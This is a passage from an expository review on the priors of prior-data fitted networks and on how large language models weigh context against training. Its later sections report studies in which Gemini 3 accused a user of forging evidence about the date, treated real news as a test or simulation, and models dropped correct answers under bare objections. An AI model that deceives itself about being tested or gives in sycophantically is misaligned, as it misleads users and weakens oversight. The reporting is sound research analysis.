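TabICL, a rival family, also uses causal models, but 30% of its tables come from models with formulas based on decision trees. A decision tree splits cases at thresholds, such as an age of 60, and gives every case in a branch the same value, so its output jumps where a neural network's would usually change smoothly. The newest version, *TabICLv2* (2026), combines neural networks, trees, Gaussian processes (random functions that are typically smooth) and other functions in a single causal model.

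The newest TabPFN is version 3.5, from September 2026. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), a November paper that applies TabPFN to materials such as explosives, still lists versions 3 and 3.5 as the latest. Version 3.5 accepts up to a million rows, compared with 1,000 for the first TabPFN. It ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). This ranking suggests that a prior made entirely of invented tables can suit much real data.

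### When real data fall outside the prior

Müller and colleagues say that Bayesian prediction requires the prior to support the dataset. They add that PFNs sometimes generalise beyond their prior, as other neural networks do, and sometimes approximate the Bayesian answer badly even within it. When and why this happens is an open question. They also note that the support of a PFN's prior is usually less well defined than in other Bayesian models, so it is harder to know which data the prior suits.

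In one of their examples of failure within the prior, they trained a PFN of the original design on coins with random biases and gave it contexts containing only heads. Under a uniform prior, the probability of another head should be 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten. But attention takes a weighted average over the context, and ten identical observations have the same average as one. The network has no information about position either, so it cannot count the heads. TabPFNv2 avoids the problem by adding columns of random noise, which make identical rows differ.

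Thomas Nagler's *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) examines what a PFN can still learn from more data, including data from outside its prior. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem of Nagler's that extends the earlier results on the nearest wrong answer to PFNs that classify independent rows. The theorem describes the ideal predictor, not the trained network. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) cites Nagler for the warning that building the right symmetries into the network, such as ignoring the order of the rows, does not guarantee that it behaves as a consistent Bayesian predictor when the task changes.

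Most PFN priors also assume that the labelled and unlabelled rows come from the same process. This assumption can fail when, for example, a user supplies labelled records from one hospital and asks about patients at another. Prior Labs cite a 2026 benchmark, BeyondArena, on which earlier PFNs did worse than carefully tuned conventional models when the test rows came from a new group or a later time.

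Prior Labs responded by writing such changes into the program. TabPFN-3's prior includes causal models that evolve over time and tasks that require extrapolation. The prior for version 3.5 adds more realistic tables in which the test rows belong to a different group from the training rows. Version 3.5 did better than version 3 on every part of BeyondArena. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large datasets, but TabPFN-3.5 matched its best competitor on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes each cell, so these results do not isolate the effect of the new prior.

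A prior that allows for change may still allow for the wrong kind of change. Drift-Resilient TabPFN learned from causal models that change over time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested it on 14 datasets in *When to Trust a PFN*, which proposes an alarm for harmful shifts. The model did not close the performance gap, and it made results measurably worse on three image-based datasets.

### Fitting the features at the expense of the labels

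A table contains features as well as labels, which creates a problem that the coin examples could not show. Suppose a program generates only two kinds of table, equally often, and a user supplies a real table that matches neither. Age and illness are unrelated in both generated kinds and in the real table.

| | Older patients | Ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age task | 99% | 50% |
| High-illness task | 50% | 90% |
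| Real table | 50% | 50% |

The user wants to predict illness, and the old-age task would give exactly the right forecast. But after 20 typical rows, with ten older patients and ten ill ones, the posterior odds favour the high-illness task by almost four billion to one. The learner therefore gives every new patient a 90% chance of being ill, although half the patients in its context are well. On the labels alone, the old-age task would be ahead by about 27,000 to one. It loses because it gives each patient only a 1% chance of being younger, and ten of the 20 patients are younger.

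Kobialka and colleagues explain this by splitting the KL divergence into two parts:

KL(truth ‖ task) = KL for the features + average KL for the labels given the features.

For the old-age task, the two parts are 2.33 and 0 bits per row, and for the high-illness task they are 0 and 0.74. Exact inference minimises the total, but the user cares only about the labels. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in label accuracy can be arbitrarily large. In their example with normal distributions, one task has the right labels and increasingly wrong features, and the other has the right features and increasingly wrong labels. The posterior always concentrates on the task with the wrong labels because its total is slightly smaller.

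The problem disappears if the program draws the feature distribution and the labeling rule independently. Kobialka and colleagues call such a prior separable. In the example, the program would then also generate tables in which 50% of patients are older and 50% are ill, so the prior would include the truth. More generally, they prove that when the posterior under a separable prior concentrates on the KL-nearest task, that task fits the labels as well as any task in the prior's support.

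The priors of current PFNs are generally not separable. In a structural causal model, one random graph produces both the features and the label. Mixing different generators usually makes the features and label dependent too, because if the features look tree-generated, the label is more likely to be tree-generated.

This dependence can also help. If a patient's features lie far from those of every well patient in the context, that is some evidence of illness, even when the context has few ill patients. A PFN with a non-separable prior learns to use such evidence from the row it is predicting. Kobialka and colleagues trained a version of TabICL to use additional unlabelled rows in the same way. With 16 to 96 labelled rows, its accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points higher than that of a matched network without those rows, a gain that would be lost with a separable prior.

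Nobody yet knows whether the dependence helps or harms deployed PFNs overall. To find out, researchers would have to retrain one at full scale on a separable version of its prior, but many of these priors are not public.

### A prior that expects little confounding

A prior can also bias conclusions about cause and effect. Suppose half of a group of patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Without the drug, 30% of severe patients and 70% of mild patients recover, and the drug adds ten percentage points in both groups. Overall, 48% of treated patients recover, compared with 62% of untreated ones. The drug appears to do harm because the treated patients were sicker to begin with, a problem statisticians call confounding.

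A learner that knows each patient's severity can correct for it. Severity lowers recovery by 40 points, and correcting for this in full changes the drug's apparent effect of −14 points to its true effect of +10. But if the prior pulls the learner's estimate of the 40 points down to 30, the learner attributes some of the disease's harm to the drug and estimates the drug's effect at only +4.

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, argue that existing PFNs are prone to this bias. When a program draws one random function for who gets treated and another for the outcome, the two seldom depend on the same features, so strong confounding is rare. They measured confounding as the gap between the true effect and the raw difference in outcomes, which is 24 points in the drug example. They computed this gap for 512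 synthetic datasets of 10,000 rows from each of three priors, those of TabPFN and of two PFNs built to estimate treatment effects, CausalPFN and CausalFM. Under all three, the gaps clustered closely around zero.

Data from thousands of patients would soon outweigh such a prior if there were only one yes-or-no feature. But with flexible models and many features, the bias may shrink more slowly than the credible interval narrows, so the interval can exclude the true effect as data accumulate. Melnychuk and colleagues cannot calculate the size of the bias for an actual PFN because its prior and its approximation to Bayesian inference are both too complex.

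Their remedy corrects the network's posterior without changing the network. For each draw from the posterior, they subtract each patient's predicted outcome from the actual one and divide this error by the probability of the treatment that the patient received. They then subtract the average weighted error for untreated patients from the average for treated patients, and add the difference to the estimated effect. In the drug example, the biased learner would predict that 72% of treated patients with mild disease recover, when 80% do. Only one in five mild patients gets the drug, so each of these errors counts five times. Together with the errors in the other three groups, they give a correction of +6 points, which restores the true effect of +10.

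The correction requires draws of whole functions, but TabPFN gives a separate forecast for each row. Melnychuk and colleagues construct the draws by repeatedly sampling new observations and updating the forecasts, much as predictive Monte Carlo does. They use TabPFN for the starting forecast and a faster formula for the updates, because TabPFN is slow and its forecasts can drift when updated on their own samples.

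They tested the method on 77 benchmark datasets, with ten runs on each. Among the versions based on TabPFN, a corrected one came closest to the large-sample distribution of the standard non-Bayesian estimator in 71% of runs. Corrected versions also had the best-calibrated uncertainty on 57% of the datasets. These figures don't measure how large the improvement was. The correction made little difference to CausalPFN, perhaps because CausalPFN had trained on synthetic patients whose outcomes were known both with and without treatment.

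The guarantee behind the correction holds only if the PFN's errors shrink fast enough as the dataset grows. In a test on synthetic data, the product of the errors in predicted outcomes and treatment probabilities stopped shrinking fast enough beyond about 5,000 rows. The main difficulty was with patients who were almost certain to receive the treatment or almost certain not to.

Fixing this bias and fixing the separability problem require opposite changes to the prior. When treatment is one of the features, a separable prior draws the rule for who gets treated independently of the rule for outcomes, and this independence makes strong confounding rare. A designer who made the prior separable to protect the label predictions could therefore worsen estimates of treatment effects.

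### Reading, sampling and rewriting the prior

Melnychuk and colleagues could check for confounding by running the programs and measuring the tables they produced. Without such a program, researchers have to infer the prior from the network's behaviour, as Aswadi and colleagues did with predictive Monte Carlo. The results are harder to interpret for tables. Kobialka and colleagues show that under a non-separable prior, even an exact Bayesian predictor's forecasts can drift when a researcher supplies the features of the new rows and samples only their labels, so drift in such a test does not prove that the network has departed from Bayes' rule.

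Designers can also change a written prior when they find a gap in it. TabPFN-2.5 did well on sine waves in general but struggled with rapid oscillations. Prior Labs improved the wave-like functions in the program and reports that TabPFN-3 performs well across the full range of frequencies. It had also redesigned the network, but it credits the prior for the improvement. Changing the prior normally requires training the model again, and training TabPFN-3 took more than eight trillion tokens. Some newer PFN-like models, however, accept a new prior at test time.

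What the designers publish determines how much outsiders can inspect. The TabICLv2 release includes code for the prior and for training and using the network, so anyone can generate the tables the network learned from.

The program doesn't fully determine what the network learns. Most priors favour simple functions, so PFNs get little training on the complex datasets that the program does generate. Müller and colleagues suggest sampling the hard cases more often. A network can also learn things that aren't written into the program. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained small PFNs only on decision trees, whose outputs are flat steps. They then gave these networks sine waves and used a simple linear formula to estimate each wave's frequency from the networks' internal activations. The formula explained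 95% of the variation in frequency, compared with 9% when the networks had random weights. In a larger network trained on the same kind of prior, they replaced the activity most closely related to frequency with activity from a different wave. The predictions shifted much of the way towards those for the other wave, so the network was using a representation of frequency.

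## What do large language models do when the context contradicts their training?

Unlike a PFN, a large language model has no written program that defines its prior. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. In principle the log-loss argument covers this stage, with each document as an episode and whatever determines its continuation as the hidden task. But nobody can list those tasks or say how often each occurred, so nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a given prompt. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and the argument doesn't cover this stage.

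Here "prior" has a looser meaning, the tendency researchers measure by asking a model a question without giving it evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is warranted. They don't claim that the rule describes how models work, because in ordinary language nobody knows a model's initial confidence or exactly how informative a source is.

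### Ten examples against a long list

In *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) asked two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, to invent credit-card transactions resembling those in a real dataset. The prompt described the fields and included zero, one, five or ten real records. For each setting, they collected 10,000 invented records and measured the distance between each field's distribution and the real one. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

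As the number of examples rose from zero to ten, the average distance for numerical fields fell from 0.49 to 0.22 for Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.13 for Mistral. Fields with named categories improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.61 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.51 for Mistral. For the cardholder's job, the distance stayed above 0.95. None of the invented transactions was fraudulent, although 0.58% of the real ones are. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training, did better. After Qwen had trained on a tenth of the real data, its distance for jobs was 0.16 and it produced 12 frauds in 10,000 records.

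Pelusi and colleagues call the failure categorical prior lock-in. They argue that a prompt cannot reshape a model's probabilities over a long list of categories because it leaves the weights unchanged. The evidence doesn't establish this explanation. The job field has 494 labels, and the most common covers only 0.75% of records, so a learner that copied the jobs from ten records would match at most 7.5% of the real distribution. Ten random records also have only a 6% chance of including a fraudulent one. The fine-tuned models saw far more data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of seeing more data.

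The sampling method alone could explain the missing frauds. At each step, the program discarded the least likely options, up to a combined probability of 5%. A model that gave fraud its correct probability of 0.58% in every record would therefore never have generated one. The fine-tuned models could still generate a few, because the other details of a transaction sometimes make fraud much more likely.

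Examples did affect some categories. Ten examples roughly halved the distance for the cardholder's US state. For gender, the distance rose from 0.13 to 0.44 for Qwen and from almost zero to 0.30 for Mistral, so the examples moved both models a long way in the wrong direction, whereas a locked prior would not have moved. The study does establish that ten examples cannot replace good prior knowledge of a long list. Fine-tuning wasn't a dependable substitute either, since Mistral produced no valid records in 1,000 attempts after training on half the data.

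### Swapped labels

Other experiments directly contradict what a model learned in training. The researcher shows the model film reviews with the labels swapped, so that every positive review is labelled NEG and every negative one POS, then asks it to label a new review. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters this way on eight tasks, using one to eight examples. On two sets of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the swapped label in 51.6% and 52.6% of cases after eight examples.

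Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override the usual meaning of a label. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. This rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the swapped one. Those two labels always differ, so even a model that had learned the swap perfectly would score zero.

On the shorter reviews, 10% of Llama's answers matched the swapped labels when it had no examples. The share rose to 13% after one example, 24% after two, 31% after four and 53% after eight. The version of Llama without instruction training reached 63%, while Gemma-3-4B reached 18%. Random guessing would give 50%, so none of these models had learned the new rule well. But Llama's share was still rising when the test stopped, as it would for a learner that gives the swapped rule a low prior and needs more evidence.

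In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (October 2025), Wang, Tse and Zhu report results that seem to contradict Krishna Kumar. They tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on text-understanding tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. They consistently replaced each correct label with a wrong one, and report that all seven models learned the new labels from examples.

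The disagreement is mostly about what counts as learning. Wang and colleagues measured the gain over a model that had seen no examples. By that measure, Llama's rise from 10% to 53% is a gain of 43 percentage points, even though 53% is close to guessing. Both papers' results are consistent with small models moving toward a contradictory rule but not fully adopting it within a few examples.

According to Krishna Kumar, Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt swapped labels, while smaller ones could not. Krishna Kumar's own results, from a narrower range of model sizes, show no steady trend. After eight examples from the shorter reviews, Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters gave the swapped label in 33%, 18% and 37% of cases. None of these three studies tested a model from 2026.

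A rough calculation shows how strong the resistance is. Suppose that under the ordinary rule 5% of labels are mistakes. Each swapped label is then 19 times as probable under the swapped rule, so an exact Bayesian learner would favour the swapped rule after five examples, even if it gave that rule a prior of one in a million. A learner still undecided after eight examples either started with a prior of about one in 17 billion or treats each example as much weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, and its answers alone don't show which.

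### How firmly a model holds an answer

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure how much evidence a model's prediction is worth. Suppose one learner with a uniform prior has seen one head in two flips, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. Both predict heads with probability 0.5. After one more head, the first predicts 0.60 and the second 0.51. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief, and define the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth.

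To measure the weight, they told a model about some earlier flips, added 16 new ones, and worked out how strongly its forecast depended on each set. If there were 64 earlier flips, an exact Bayesian learner would give them four times the influence of the new ones. A model that gave both sets equal influence would be treating the 64 earlier flips as if there were only 16.

They applied this test to nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed all 64 earlier flips, and others gave only the numbers of heads and tails. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so both kinds of prompt contain the same evidence and should be worth 64 flips. The full list was worth between 20 and 53, depending on the model, and the summary between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In the models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary was worth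 a few dozen flips whether it described 8 flips or 64.

No prior over coin biases can produce this difference, because the list and the summary have the same likelihood ratio for any two biases. Li and colleagues conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and recompute its weight from whatever text they reread. Written reasoning helped a great deal. When a model first wrote down the counts, the 64 flips were worth between 58 and 67 flips, whether listed or summarized, but the answer followed the written count even when it was wrong.

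How much Llama-3.1-8B used the evidence also depended on the question. Its forecast for the next flip followed a list of 64 flips fairly closely, but its estimate of how many heads to expect in the next hundred barely depended on the same list. An exact learner would derive both answers from one posterior. In a language model, the prior measured with one question may therefore differ from the prior measured with another.

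### Explaining the evidence away

A learner can also keep a belief by attributing the contrary evidence to some other cause. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. The review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces Karpathy's account. When Karpathy showed the model images, news articles and encyclopedia entries, it replied that Karpathy had faked them all with generative AI. It cited tiny details in real search thumbnails as signs of forgery.

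Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, it searched the internet and accepted the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ended in 2024. Karpathy thinks this was an early version with out-of-date standing instructions, so the released model may have behaved differently.

Bayes' rule can produce the same stubbornness. Suppose a learner starts with three hypotheses:

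- It is 2024 and the user is honest (98.9%).
- It is 2024 and the user is forging evidence (1%).
- It is 2025 and the user is honest (0.1%).

The user then supplies an article dated 2025. An honest user in 2024 could not have such an article, so the probability of the first hypothesis drops to zero. If the article is equally likely under the other two, the odds between them stay at ten to one in favor of forgery. The article therefore mainly raises the learner's probability of forgery, from 1% to 91%, while the probability that the year is 2025 is only 9%. A hundred more articles would not change these probabilities, because a forger would supply them too.

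Evidence can show that it is 2025 only if a forger would be less likely to produce it than a genuine source would. If one forged article in five contained an obvious mistake, each article without one would multiply the odds in favour of 2025 by 1.25, and a learner that started at ten to one against 2025 would favour it after 11 articles. Search results that the learner retrieves itself are much harder to forge. If a forger had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling them, a single search pointing to 2025 would turn the same starting odds into a hundred to one in favour.

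This calculation takes the meaning of each piece of evidence as given, but Gemini also misread the evidence in its replies, treating ordinary details of genuine images as signs of forgery. A learner that uses its current belief to interpret unclear details, and then counts them as independent support for that belief, can become more certain of it with every genuine document.

Gemini adopted the right hypothesis after one search, so that hypothesis was already available to it, unlike in cases where explaining the anomalies requires a hypothesis the learner lacks. The training text may explain why the model gave it so little probability. If a model's training data end in 2024, almost all the articles in them dated late 2025 are fiction, forecasts or fabrications, so treating such an article as invented would usually have been correct during training.

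The released model behaved similarly. Alice Blair reported in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) that it treated a factual newsletter as fiction while editing it, partly because its instructions gave a date in November 2025. Blair also found that it often put the probability of being in a simulated environment above 99%. She suspects that Google trained the model on so many tests that it learned too high a prior for being in one. The belief that it is being tested is even harder to refute than the belief that a user is lying, because whoever runs a test could also fake the search results.

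In February 2026, Jeff Kaufman found the model doing this with its search tool on. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes summaries of its reasoning, in which it treats real news as satire, an alternate reality or a test of how it handles invented scenarios. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable. When asked who led the US Department of War, it reasoned that the reports looked false but named the right person. It did so by treating the evidence as the premise of a hypothetical, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would have concluded that it had updated.

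Controlled experiments also show that other models can state one date while their wording implies another. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models what year it was. They also gave the models phrases such as "In 2030 there", varying the year, and noted the year at which the most likely next verb changed from past to present or future. Before instruction training, the year implied by the verbs differed from the end of the training data by an average of only ten months across 13 models, which fits the idea that the training text sets this tendency.

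The researchers then told models that it was a different year. The stated year changed as instructed in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by the verbs changed as instructed in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with altered dates moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. The stated and implied years also seem to depend on different internal mechanisms, so the models may not have a single belief about the date that evidence could change.

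There is little evidence on later models. The AI company Opper publishes transcripts in which several models debate a question. In *What year is it today*, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept to 2024 and dismissed other models' later dates as apparent hallucinations. In *AI Roundtable Debate*, Claude Opus 4.6 called a citation from March 2026 suspicious and kept to 2025. In another Opper debate, a model that had first chosen 2025 switched to 2026 because a search result and another model's system date agreed. These are single runs, and other models' claims are weak evidence of the date anyway. The transcripts show that the behaviour persisted after Gemini 3 and was not confined to Google's models, but not how common it is.

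### Changing an answer without evidence

Models also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call sycophancy, of giving up correct answers when a user merely objects. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this separately from justified changes of mind. When a model had answered correctly, they named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. In another condition, they presented the same note as the user's own opinion. The results below are averages over four sets of questions.

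| Model | Abandons a correct answer after an objection | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the user states the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models abandoned correct answers after an objection more often than they corrected wrong ones after reading evidence. Qwen3-8B abandoned correct answers far less often than the Llama models and corrected wrong ones nearly as often, so a model that responds to evidence need not also give in to objections.

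A user's objection can be useful evidence, because users are sometimes right. Suppose a question has four options, and the user names the correct one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. A learner that is 90% sure of its answer should keep it when the user names another option, but become only 75% sure of it. A learner that is only 40% sure should switch. The four models answered only about half the questions correctly at the start, so some of their correct answers were probably close to guesses, and giving those up may have been reasonable. Shapira and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should judge an update by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right.

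In their own experiments, the researchers tested four leading models of 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option, attributing it to the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a lookup tool. The models adopted the claim more often when the source seemed more reliable or had a better stated record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models tended to follow the credible source.

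A user's bare assertion still moved the models more than the same assertion from a neutral third party. The effect was about as large when the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe sycophancy as giving a claim too much weight as evidence, rather than as the attempt to win approval that one might expect from models rewarded in training for pleasing users.

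Models that resist users' suggestions often resist good evidence too. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the well-supported corrections. Instructing a single model not to defer to users made it less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and credible sources, so differences in confidence between models can't fully explain the pattern.

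Training has a similar side effect. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when given evidence. Training models both to keep correct answers and to correct mistakes worked better, but it still failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

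### Why one low prior cannot explain both failures

Gemini dismissed multiple genuine articles, while other models abandoned correct answers after a single unsupported sentence. A low prior could explain why Gemini rejected the articles, but not why the other models changed their answers. The prior enters Bayes' rule once, before any evidence, and doesn't depend on who proposes an answer. A learner that needs strong evidence to accept an answer should be especially hard to persuade with an unsupported assertion.

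The difference must come partly from how the models weigh their sources. Shapira and colleagues changed only who suggested a given answer to a question, so the prior for that answer was the same in each case. In Bayesian terms, Gemini assigned a high probability to the user being dishonest, and the sycophantic models treated users as more reliable than they were.

A Bayesian learner could combine these attitudes if its prior covered sources as well as facts. It might assume, for example, that people are honest about trivia but like to play tricks about the date. But a theory that adds a new assumption about sources for each result can fit any behaviour. To test the Bayesian explanation, researchers would have to measure separately how confident a model is and how reliable it takes a source to be, then use both to predict how far its answer will move. Shapira and colleagues show that models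 respond to a source's stated accuracy in the right direction, but they don't show that models respond by the right amount.

A model's view of its sources, even if accurate, would not fully explain how it uses context. Li and colleagues' models relied on a list of coin flips and a summary of the same flips to different degrees, although both came from the same source. Experiments on model weights also suggest that language models have more than one way of using context. In each of two small models, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users and accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, but they could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples almost as well as before. A model's willingness to believe a claim is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it can learn a new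 rule from examples.

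## Can the learner revise its own prior?

There is a short argument that a frozen network cannot revise its prior:

1. Meta-training stores the task prior in the network's weights.
2. Nobody changes the weights after training.
3. The context can only shift probability among tasks that the prior already allows.
4. Therefore no context can add a task to the support.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, also conclude that for any learner that relies on Bayes' rule alone, the truth must be "already partially believed before it can become known". They add that the learner has no way to suspect that its prior leaves out the truth. A theorem by Joseph Doob implies that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner is certain in advance that its posterior will settle on the truth. It calculates this with its own prior, so it is just as certain when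 the prior leaves out the truth.

Designers can unfreeze the weights, but this has drawbacks. The claim about the context is a theorem about Bayes' rule, which trained networks follow only approximately. For example, the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on part of a sphere could also learn vectors from the rest of it. They already had this ability when training ended, so training had given them a broader effective prior than the training tasks required, and they did not revise it when given those vectors.

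A frozen network's weights fix a probability distribution over sequences, in which the probability of each sequence is the product of the network's forecasts along it. Each forecast is this distribution conditioned on the context. A network that appears to revise its prior is therefore carrying out a response it learned in training, and the range of situations those responses cover is what matters. For instance, the weights can store several priors and a way to choose among them.

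### Inferring the prior from earlier datasets

Suppose that at 99 mints in a hundred, one coin in a million lands heads two-thirds of the time and the rest land heads one-third of the time. At the remaining mint, half the coins are of each kind. A learner that starts with these probabilities has a hyperprior, which is a prior over priors. If it receives a two-thirds coin from an unknown mint, it needs about 23 flips on average to reach even odds that the coin is a two-thirds coin. Once it is sure of that, it also gives odds of about 5,000 to one that the coin came from the mint where half the coins are of that kind. It then gives the next coin from the same mint an even chance of being a two-thirds coin before the first flip.

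Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer to make this kind of inference, so that users could change its prior without retraining it. Each training episode starts by drawing a prior at random. In the simplest version, the prior for each of eight regression coefficients is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a shared centre anywhere from −8 to 8. The program draws 21 tasks from this prior and generates a dataset of 50 noisy points from each. The transformer reads the first 20 datasets, with markers between them, and then predicts the last one point by point. Only its predictions for the last dataset count towards the loss.

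The 20 earlier datasets together reveal 160 coefficients, which determine the prior's centre to within about 0.08. The learner can therefore start the new task with a standard deviation of about 1 for each new coefficient, compared with 4.7 without those datasets.

A network could also misuse the earlier datasets by treating all the data as coming from a single task. To test this, Zhu and colleagues kept the new task's data fixed and changed the earlier datasets. The network's forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor that knew the correct prior than to those of one that pooled the data.

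They then tested centres outside the training range. An exact Bayesian learner with the training hyperprior cannot learn such a centre. If the true centre is 10, it settles on 8, the nearest value the hyperprior allows, however many datasets it sees. The table gives results for a version of the task with yes-or-no outputs and 20 points from the new task. The figures are KL divergences, in thousandths, from a predictor that knows the true prior.

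| Predictor | Centre 0 | Centre 8 | Centre 10 (outside training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference with the training hyperprior | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Transformer with earlier datasets | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Transformer without earlier datasets | 12.6 | 37.0 | 62.7 |

The transformer with earlier datasets did slightly better outside the range than Bayesian inference with the hyperprior the transformer was trained on. Zhu and colleagues also tested priors distorted by a random spiral-shaped transformation, with a centre of 12. The two methods had nearly the same error on these, 0.26 and 0.25, but the transformer took six milliseconds and the Bayesian calculation took more than four hours.

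The transformers could extrapolate only to a limited range of new priors. One trained only on near-normal priors (t-distributions with about 20 degrees of freedom) also handled tails as heavy as those of a t-distribution with about three degrees of freedom. It failed at one degree of freedom or fewer, where the distribution has no mean. Networks trained on heavier tails did better. Bayesian inference with the matching hyperprior failed on almost the same priors as the transformers.

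More information about the prior sometimes made the predictions worse. One network, trained with up to ten earlier datasets, had a KL divergence of 0.0014 when given ten and 0.032 when given twenty. For Bayesian inference, the divergence fell slightly, from 0.0025 to 0.0022. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the network's increase to the input being longer than those it was trained on.

A more serious failure occurred with temperature records from central Europe. The network predicted temperatures in a small area over 18 hours, with or without two extra datasets from other periods in the same area. When training covered a whole year, the extra datasets improved its predictions, including those for the following year. When training covered only the first half of 2019 and the test covered the second half, they raised the mean squared error from 0.007 to 1.254, even though they had improved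 predictions on validation data from the last two weeks of the training period. The network had not been trained to adapt to a change of season, so the extra datasets did not help it adjust to the new prior as intended.

### The limit moves up a level

The hyperprior is fixed, because every training episode draws its prior from the same distribution over priors. The original argument therefore applies to priors as well as tasks. If every training prior has a single peak, an exact learner will never infer a prior with two peaks, even if the coefficients in the earlier datasets fall into two separate groups. Designers could add a distribution over hyperpriors, but that distribution would also be fixed.

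Moving the limit up is enough when the remaining mistake only makes the true task improbable. The learner that puts the centre at 8 instead of 10 still gives positive density to every possible coefficient. The wrong centre adds at most about 23 bits to its average total log-loss, however long the episode. But if every prior in the hyperprior's support excludes a task, learning from earlier datasets cannot add it.

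The method also needs several datasets whose tasks come from the same prior as the new task, and someone has to know which datasets those are. It doesn't help a learner that meets a kind of task for the first time.

### "Something else" needs a likelihood

A designer might instead follow Cromwell's rule and give a little prior probability to "something else", a catch-all hypothesis that could gain probability when all the listed tasks fit the evidence badly. But Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, and the catch-all has no likelihood until someone decides how probable it makes each possible observation.

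Suppose a learner observes the coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. It gives 99% probability to fixed biases, spread uniformly, and 1% to a catch-all for anything else. The designer might make every sequence of flips equally probable under the catch-all. After 20 alternating flips, the catch-all's likelihood is then about 3.7 times that of the fixed biases, so its probability rises only to about 4%. The learner would also gain nothing by adopting the catch-all, because it predicts each flip with probability 1/2.

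Alternatively, the catch-all could predict each flip from how often heads and tails have followed the previous result. After the same 20 flips, its likelihood is about 18,000 times that of the fixed biases, which raises its probability above 99%. It then gives the correct next flip a probability of 10/11. But it is no longer a catch-all, because it assumes that each flip depends on the one before. It would fail on a coin that repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, tails, since heads and tails follow heads equally often.

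Gelman and Shalizi also argue that even if somebody could calculate a likelihood for "none of the above", adding it would not be a small technical repair, because it would generally change the posterior substantially. The broadest catch-all is the universal prior that Hutter defends, which covers every process a computer could simulate, but no computer can calculate its forecasts exactly.

### Checking the model from outside

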